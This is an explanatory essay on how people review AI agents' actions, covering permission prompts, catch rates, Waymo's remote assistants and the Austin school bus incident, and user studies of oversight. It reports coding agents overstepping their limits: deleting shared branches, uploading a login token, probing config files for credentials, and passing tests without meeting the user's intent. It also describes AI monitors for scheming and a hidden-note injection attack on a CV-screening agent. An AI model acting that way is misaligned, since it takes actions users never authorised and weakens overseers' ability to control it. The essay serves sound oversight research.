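# Who reviews AI agents' actions, and whether cheap human review is good oversight

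## What does a person do when reviewing an agent's actions?

In human review of AI agents, a person approves, refuses or checks what an agent does while it carries out a task. An agent is an AI system that works in several steps using tools, such as a command line, a browser or a vehicle's controls. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs a person's input, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the loop with an expense claim. The agent reads each photographed receipt, picks out the vendor and the amount, and files the claim through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again.

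Tools also let an agent do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some entries from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a codebase) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database.

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part before a system's output takes effect. People use the phrase for different jobs. The person may read a one-page plan, glance at two hundred commands, or look only at the finished work.

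### Where a person can step in

These jobs are easiest to see with coding agents, because each step leaves a written record. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a programmer asks the coding agent Claude Code to "fix the failing tests." Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

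The programmer can step in before the agent changes any code by asking for a plan. The agent then explores the project and writes out what it intends to do, and normally it cannot edit the source until the programmer approves. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the programmer can approve the plan and let a second AI model check the actions that follow, approve it but review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to plan some more. A programmer who chooses the first option may not look at anything again until the work is over. Anthropic argues that plans move a person's attention from single steps to the overall strategy, where users most want to exercise judgment. But an agent can depart from an approved plan. If it planned to repair a function, it can still, twenty steps later, delete the test that the function keeps failing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell,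 Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

A reviewer can check single actions at an approval gate, where an agent must stop until the reviewer allows or refuses the next action. A permission prompt is the message that asks a person to allow that action. In Claude Code's manual mode, there is a gate before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Reading the error messages would raise no prompt, but each edit and each test run could raise one. Users of Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent, can choose whether it asks before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave its sandbox (a walled-off area with limited access to the rest of the machine), or never. They can also approve a whole type of action for the rest of a session, as OpenAI (2026) explains in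 *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. After that, nobody reviews later actions of that type. In both products, an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, can take over the gate. In current versions of Claude Code, it does so by default.

The programmer can also watch the agent work. Pressing Escape cancels whatever the agent is running, and a typed correction reaches it as soon as its current calls finish. The agent does not wait for approval as it would at a gate, so anything it does while the programmer looks away goes through unreviewed.

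When the agent reports that it has finished, the programmer can check the result, usually by reading a diff, a line-by-line list of what changed. This is the most familiar kind of review, but it misses faults that don't show in the output. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes one that Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh observed in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analysis. The agent had to average the speeds of all the fruit flies with a light on and with it off, then compare the two. It produced a tidy file with values inside the accepted range. The researchers discovered that it had used one fly instead of the whole group only when they went back over its steps. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

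To go back over an agent's steps, a person audits its logs. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a file, and Codex can export records of the user's requests, the approval decisions and the results of each tool. These records get long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. Anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words. An audit comes too late to stop the action, but it can lead someone to change the agent's permissions before the next task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this slower kind of control systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of single outputs.

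### What a review needs if it is to change anything

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard it is not enough that a person was present and clicked. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what has to be true of the person, and answer with causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Passi and Singh's list for agents is knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. For someone looking at a permission prompt, the practical requirements in these lists come to five:

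- information that reveals the fault
- the knowledge to recognise it
- time to use both
- the authority to refuse
- a moment when refusal still helps

In one incident logged by Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete every match. A reviewer asked to approve the command might see only the command itself, which doesn't name the branches it would delete. Even with a list of those branches, the reviewer has to know that they are shared copies, which colleagues may be using, and that the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Checking takes a few minutes and interrupts the reviewer's other work.

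A reviewer can have the information that reveals a fault and still not recognise it. In the fly laboratory, one task involved labelling the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. The shift is visible on the screen, but only a person who knows both conventions is likely to look for it.

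A reviewer can lack authority over a system even when they have a button that is supposed to control it. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to influence a system "pseudo-options". Examples include a broken stop button and a workplace where the system disregards the person's decisions by default.

When a person should review an action depends on what it touches. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a programmer who finds a bad edit an hour later can restore the old version. The snapshots do not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. Checking the finished result may therefore be enough for an edit to a local file, but a reviewer needs to refuse the deletion of a shared branch before it happens.

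Passi and Singh argue that the companies building agents supply these conditions unevenly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. They also concede that an agent loses much of its value if someone has to review every action. I doubt that adding prompts can solve that problem.

A reviewer can have all five and still fail to examine an action. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many repeated approval requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when available evidence shows that it is wrong, and it can affect someone who reads every prompt. Rubber-stamping is approving without examining, whatever the cause. Such failures are why Sterz and colleagues include self-control among their conditions. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful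 that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

A reviewer who reads each prompt can look the same from the outside as one who does not. Telling them apart requires three quantities. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer stops. The base rate is the share of reviewed actions that are harmful.

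Suppose an agent raises 10,000 permission prompts and 10 of them are dangerous, a base rate of 0.1%. These invented numbers illustrate how five different reviewers would score.

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused (of 10) | Harmless prompts refused (of 9,990) | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never reads, approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Catches half, with a few false alarms | 5 | 5 | 99.9% |
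| Refuses ten prompts at random | about 0 | about 10 | 99.9% |
| Catches everything, but is jumpy | 10 | 100 | 98.9% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who refuses at random have the same approval rate. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the approval rate is 1 − [*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*]. When *b* is 0.1%, lowering the catch rate from 100% to zero raises the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points, while raising the false alarm rate by one point lowers it by about one point. So the approval rate mostly reflects how often the reviewer stops harmless actions.

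Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may, but we can't tell from the approval rate. In the invented example, a 97% approval rate means 300 refusals, which could include all ten dangerous prompts or none of them.

Only a measured catch rate can show how well a reviewer stops dangerous actions, and measuring it requires knowing which actions were dangerous. Waiting for real cases is slow and gives a poor estimate. If a reviewer stops five of ten dangerous prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 19% to 81%. The alternative is a seeded test, in which someone puts an unmarked item with a known correct answer in the reviewer's ordinary queue. Anthropic did something close to this with paid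 testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

A reviewer's catch rate needs to be read with the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects every action will catch every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, adds a check that would also suit human reviewers. It counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer rejects an error and names the rule that the error broke, which separates recognizing the error from general suspicion.

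### Three purposes of review

Organisations use review to prevent harm, to assign responsibility and to produce training data. Catch rates matter most when the aim is to prevent harm. A single click on "approve" can serve all three purposes, so they are easy to confuse. Mitchell and colleagues trace the human in the loop to three separate traditions. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses help train the model.

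An organisation can assign responsibility for an action if it has a record of who approved it. A log provides that record whether or not the person read the prompt, so an organisation that mainly wants a name on the record has little reason to pay for careful reading. Passi and Singh warn that users then become "moral crumple zones", people better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible only if they had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. On their account, someone who approves an action without these may be blamed for it but is not morally responsible. What the law requires of the person who signs is a separate question.

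Review that produces data can happen after the action, because a correct label is useful even when the harm is done. Anthropic built part of the test set for its automated reviewer this way, from 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later. Such a set can include only the faults that somebody noticed. Approving harmful actions without reading them is worse for training than leaving them out of the data, because a model trained on those approvals learns that the actions were acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop, in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight.

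## Who reviews agents' actions today?

When a person reviews an agent's action, it is usually the person who gave the agent the task. Nobody selects or trains these reviewers. Anyone who installs a coding agent can become one, from a senior engineer to someone who has never opened a command line. Reviewing interrupts their own work, and they aren't paid extra for it. They typically see one command or edit, plus as much of the earlier session as they choose to read. They know what they meant by the request, which a stranger would have to guess. For example, the user who asked for a clean-up of "old branches" knew which branches to include. Even so, users approve nearly every action they are asked to review.

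Companies count on users to notice odd behaviour. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage", which means employees spotting such behaviour while working with the company's models.

In software teams, a colleague often reads an agent's finished code before it joins the shared version. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone has to accept. The reviewer earns a programmer's salary and usually knows the codebase. They see the code changes, the test results and a summary, which the agent may also have written. They generally don't see the commands the agent ran while working, so they could miss, for example, that it uploaded a login token. Agents also write code faster than colleagues can read it.

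### Laboratory staff who read flagged sessions

After a session ends, AI companies also have employees read what the agent did. There is far too much for people to read, so a model goes through it first. OpenAI described such a system for its internal coding agents in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking checks each agent's tool use and internal reasoning for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and passes suspicious cases to people.

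AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months, and that about 1,000 conversations reached a human reader. Many of those came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour to test the system. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming.

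That works out at about 45 conversations a week, and the number at Anthropic is similar. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, reports that about 50 sessions a week remain after a second automated stage filters out false alarms. The reviewers are AI control researchers, who study how to stop a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. One of them working full time could spend about 48 minutes on each session. Few other reviewers of agents can have that much expertise and time for each case.

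Human reviewers read only what the models select, so they cannot catch anything the models pass over. OpenAI reports that its monitor consistently does better than employees' own reports of trouble. This is encouraging, though the comparison leaves out any trouble that both missed. The published figures count sessions, but the number of reviewers and their pay are not public.

People do even less of the reviewing in larger searches. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. Anthropic instead used its own models, along with tools for inspecting what happens inside a model. It still didn't find an incident from January until August.

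Another search covered chats that contractors had with Anthropic's models to produce training feedback. These were conversations rather than agents' actions, but models and people divided the work in the same way. For a time, the chats had run without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a model checked every message people sent in that period and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The random sample included only deliberate attempts, so it can't be used to estimate what the model missed in ordinary chats.

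### People hired to supervise

Some companies hire people solely to help or check an automated system, sometimes through outsourcers, which supply staff under contract. One outsourcer, TaskUs, advertises for people in the United States to support autonomous vehicles. According to TechSpot, remote workers in the Philippines oversaw most of the orders that went through Presto, a voice-ordering system for drive-through restaurants.

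Remote assistance for driverless vehicles is the best documented work of this kind, because in February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about it and published their replies. He did not ask about pay, and no company disclosed a wage. Interiano (2026) came closest, writing in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks are employees who can receive an annual bonus, shares and benefits.

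The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures they later gave Senator Edward J. Markey's office, which published the figures in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the person.

| Company | Where the staff work | Working day | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12-hour shifts | not given |
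| May Mobility | Michigan | just under 7 hours of active work, 80 minutes of breaks | 100–140, worst case 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | not given | 300 to the person, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | not given | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | about 7.5 hours of active work, plus breaks | not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 9-hour shifts | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
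| Zoox | United States | not given | worst case 333 |

At most of these companies the staff can only advise, and the vehicle does the driving. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets senior staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company says nobody has used it outside training.

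### What Waymo's cars ask people

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo calls them "remote assistance agents", but "assistants" is less confusing because they are people.

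Assistants answer cars' requests but don't watch the cars, so the ratio doesn't mean that one person is watching 43 cars. When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available assistant with the right certification. The assistant usually answers within seconds and is then free to take a request from another car. So an assistant may know nothing about what happened in the minutes before the request.

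Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told Markey that the cars' requests for help range from checking whether a car is occupied or dirty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed without help, and the software resolves the vast majority before an assistant replies. A senior team, all in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California. An assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate.

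The car controls its own driving throughout and can reject the advice. McNamara describes a car that received a suggested route, detected a cyclist about to enter it, and waited until the road was clear before following the suggestion.

Every assistant needs a driving licence and a clean driving record of at least five years. In the Philippines, the country's Land Transportation Office must recognise the licence, and applicants must speak English at an upper-intermediate level. Waymo trains assistants on the road rules where its cars drive. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US driving exam, and found no other company with a similar policy. The objection has some force for requests that depend on traffic law, but not for requests about matters such as a dirty seat.

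Markey's office also criticises the delays. Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it concedes that no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second would matter to someone who was steering, but much less to someone who takes several seconds to look at a picture and answer a question, particularly if the car has stopped.

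Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and on handle time, the average time a worker spends on one item. Team leads check a sample of past answers and hold monthly coaching sessions. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification at once and must retrain before returning to live work. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, visited one of the sites for several days and confirmed that Waymo follows an industry guideline on remote assistance. Most reviewers of agents get less outside scrutiny than this. But McNamara gave no error rate, and following the guideline doesn't show whether that rate is high or low.

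### How often the cars need help

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles request help from remote staff and how often the answer changes the vehicle's plan. All seven refused to say. Waymo keeps these figures by city and time of day, but McNamara called them trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging the software, since the software resolves most of them itself. May Mobility replied that companies count differently and that its numbers could mislead. Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

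An outsider can't tell from the ratio of one assistant to 43 vehicles how often the cars need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of staff time a week. Waymo was then providing about 400,000 paid trips a week, which leaves about 106 seconds of staff time per trip. If a request took ten seconds (an invented figure), the assistants could be handling ten requests on every trip, or one every hundred trips and sitting idle nearly all day.

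That ratio has probably changed since February. Waymo operated in six US cities then and, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), in 15 by August. McNamara expects requests per mile to keep falling and staffing to change accordingly, so the number of assistants may not grow in proportion to the fleet.

Waymo also declined to describe any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Two weeks later, the NTSB published an account of a case in which a remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

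### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road in Austin, Texas. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus was in the right-hand westbound lane with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

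The stopped Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed it on the right. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The car had stopped as the law requires, and a person's answer set it moving again. An approval gate normally risks letting a bad action through, but here it would have been better if nobody had answered until the bus pulled away.

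Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems to explain the error well. The assistant was in Michigan, so offshore labour was not the cause, and most likely held a US licence, though the NTSB does not mention it. A connection delay of a fraction of a second matters only if the scene changes in that time, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off.

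What did go wrong is a matter of inference, because the NTSB has not published what the assistant saw or how long they looked.

The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could be an answer to either. It is not public whether the assistant could also reply that they couldn't tell. The prompt also leaves out the consequences of a wrong answer. A mistaken "No" could send the empty car towards a child crossing the road, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would have kept it waiting a little longer. An assistant asked "Is it safe and legal to pass this bus?" might have looked more carefully.

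The assistant may also have had a poor view. The bus stood on the far side of the road, and at least three cars drove between it and the Waymo. Any of them could have briefly hidden the stop arms, and a strobing light is dark part of the time. An assistant who knows that Waymo measures handle time has a reason not to wait for a second look.

Four other drivers had passed the bus by the time the assistant replied, and someone more than a thousand miles away might have taken that as a sign that the bus's signals were off. This is weak evidence, since people also pass stopped school buses illegally. Education Week (2026) notes that some security videos show human drivers passing school buses alongside automated vehicles. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing traffic had prompted the Waymo to contact the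 assistant, but the NTSB gives only the sequence of events.

The car's ability to reject advice did not help. Markey's office sees this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice. I think the assurances may still hold for hazards the car can detect itself, such as the cyclist in McNamara's example. In this case, though, the software had sent a question about the fact that would have shown the advice to be wrong. If it did so because it could not establish that fact reliably, it had little basis for overruling the reply.

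### Later investigations and Waymo's defence

One wrong answer doesn't show how often remote assistants err, and remote assistance may have played little part in Waymo's wider trouble with school buses. Austin's school district had counted about two dozen incidents by January 2026, but the number that involved an assistant's answer is not public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is investigating a software defect that could make cars pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update the software, though it said it had finished installing the update in November.

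School bus incidents continued after the update. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added an incident of 25 March to its investigation, and that Waymo had refused the school district's request to keep its cars off the road when children were boarding and leaving buses. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that a recall query is not a finding of fault.

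The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January event, and its account is still preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, which would be January 2027 at the earliest.

Waymo defends itself mainly by pointing to outcomes. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in January that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that Waymo was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). The company also says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is some evidence of improvement, but police issue a citation only if someone reports the violation, and schools close for much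 of the summer. The number of violations per stopped bus would be better evidence.

More broadly, McNamara reports that over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. That figure includes the effects of any mistakes the assistants made, so it is a good reason to think the service as a whole is safer than ordinary driving. But it doesn't separate the assistants' contribution from the software's, and it would be about the same if the assistants were often wrong about questions that rarely lead to a crash.

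## How often do people catch a dangerous action by a coding agent?

Anthropic's paid testers stopped about one in seven of a coding agent's dangerous commands. In several smaller experiments, people caught roughly 40% to 60% of an agent's faults. But in most of those experiments, reviewing was the participants' only task, whereas someone using a coding agent is usually trying to get something else done.

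### One planted command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer, auto mode, on the same commands.

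The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Stopping the six additional commands would have required a person to answer every prompt in more than a thousand sessions.

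The testers were also worse than usual at catching what auto mode missed. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught six, or 5%, and a result that low would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of such experiments. Some commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous, for both people and the model, but Anthropic's article doesn't list the commands. If so, a person reviewing what an automated reviewer had allowed would see mostly the hard cases.

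The human catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. Approval fatigue is an obvious explanation for the fall, but testers who reached their fiftieth prompt before the dangerous one appeared may also have clicked quickly from the start. The article doesn't say how Anthropic chose when the dangerous command would appear. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands.

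The study doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the 5% is hard to interpret. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, then by the end of a long session they were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

### Would users do better on their own projects?

Real users might catch dangerous actions more often than the 13.6% rate for testers. A tester has no code to lose and can guess that a command in a test environment won't hurt anyone. Someone working on their own project has more reason to read the prompt and knows more about what the command would affect.

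Other features of the study could also have made the catch rate too high. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. Each session contained a dangerous command, probably far more often than an ordinary user meets one, and people who rarely see danger have less reason to look for it. The planted command also replaced the agent's real request, so it may have looked out of place, whereas real dangerous actions often fit the task. Anthropic's March 2026 account of auto mode describes agents that seem to be solving the problem sensibly but go further than the user allowed, for example by searching configuration files for another login token after the first one fails.

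It isn't clear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in the text but as "paid developers" in the chart caption. Because each person saw only one planted command, the study can't show whether a few careful people would catch nearly all of them or most people would catch one occasionally.

Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, so it had an interest in a result that favoured auto mode, and it chose the commands. This is more reason to doubt the 89% than the 13.6%, since "clearly dangerous" commands should be the easiest for an automated reviewer to catch. The version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March caught 83% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped.

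Results were much worse in ambiguous cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Some of these were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode does not check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

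Nobody has tested people on the same ambiguous tasks. When Anthropic examined the real actions that auto mode had wrongly allowed, it found that the model had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users might have an advantage here because they know what they agreed to. The testers in the August study had no such advantage, because judging the actions didn't depend on what they had meant by an instruction.

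It may also be hard to say what counts as a catch in such cases. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged whether each of 125 agent actions was too risky to run automatically. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These doubts can't easily explain the gap that Anthropic's study found for clearly dangerous commands. If users on their own projects caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 41%. The study is much weaker evidence about a careful expert working on an important system. Anthropic wrote in March that replacing someone who carefully checks every action with auto mode was "arguably a regression", and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

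### Experiments with other agents and other faults

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like an ordinary permission prompt. In it, 80 unpaid volunteers approved or denied requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. In one case, the user has said that an outside auditor may receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows.

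Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the agent's next action, stopped 45% of the unsafe requests and 8% of the safe ones. Their median decision took 16 seconds. Other volunteers also saw the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. They stopped 67.5% of the unsafe requests and took 39 seconds. So people given the conventional prompt missed many unsafe requests partly because they had not been shown the evidence. Volunteers who also saw a summary of the consequences stopped 76%, though the improvement over the version with just the restriction and log could be due to chance.

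Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each action.

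Their choices depended heavily on the action. Only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, because a person can decide when asked that an unrequested call is a good idea. Yan still counts the call as overreach, so the 59.6% understates how often people stopped something they didn't want.

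Yan had another 35 people write standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules could have spared them repeated decisions, but they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that overreached, they approved 133 of 199 requests. This group blocked about 40% of the overreach, less than the people who were asked to approve each action.

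#### Checking finished work

A defect in finished code can be harder to see than a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

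Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the fix rate. People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Those who missed it still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

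Some working developers also rely on passing tests, which worked badly in this experiment. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers treating test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. This shortcut is understandable when the code is long, but an agent can pass a test without doing what the user wanted.

A visible failure made the participants in the Python study more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one in which the checks had failed, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

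*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that looks up answers on the web. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong, using a record of the agent's steps and screenshots. For half of the answers, they used a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the evidence.

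People found errors faster with the new display, but the published averages imply they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. When they wrongly accepted an answer, the new display raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. It put a green tick on each requirement the agent counted as met, even when the agent was wrong, which may have reassured them.

#### When supervision helped, and when people noticed almost nothing

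People can be better at avoiding manipulative website designs when they supervise an agent than when they do the task themselves. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used websites with such designs, including a box already ticked to share personal data. They did some tasks alone, and for others they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, and could stop it. When supervising, people avoided the manipulation more often for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. Two thirds of the people working alone fell for the ticked box, compared with a fifth of those supervising.

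The people supervising the agent did well partly because they stopped it whenever it did something unexpected, whether or not they had noticed a manipulative design. They reported noticing fewer of these designs than when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. This caution doesn't help when the agent picks the wrong product without doing anything that looks unusual.

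People noticed far less in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of CVs, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. For instance, a hidden note in a CV could make the agent recommend the wrong person. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the attack. Nobody had told them to look for one, and they were busy with the task.

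The next table compares the studies that measured how many faults people caught. For the study that tested several kinds of prompt, it shows the result for the conventional prompt.

| Study | Reviewers | Faulty items | Caught | Harmless items refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one per session | 13.6% | not given |
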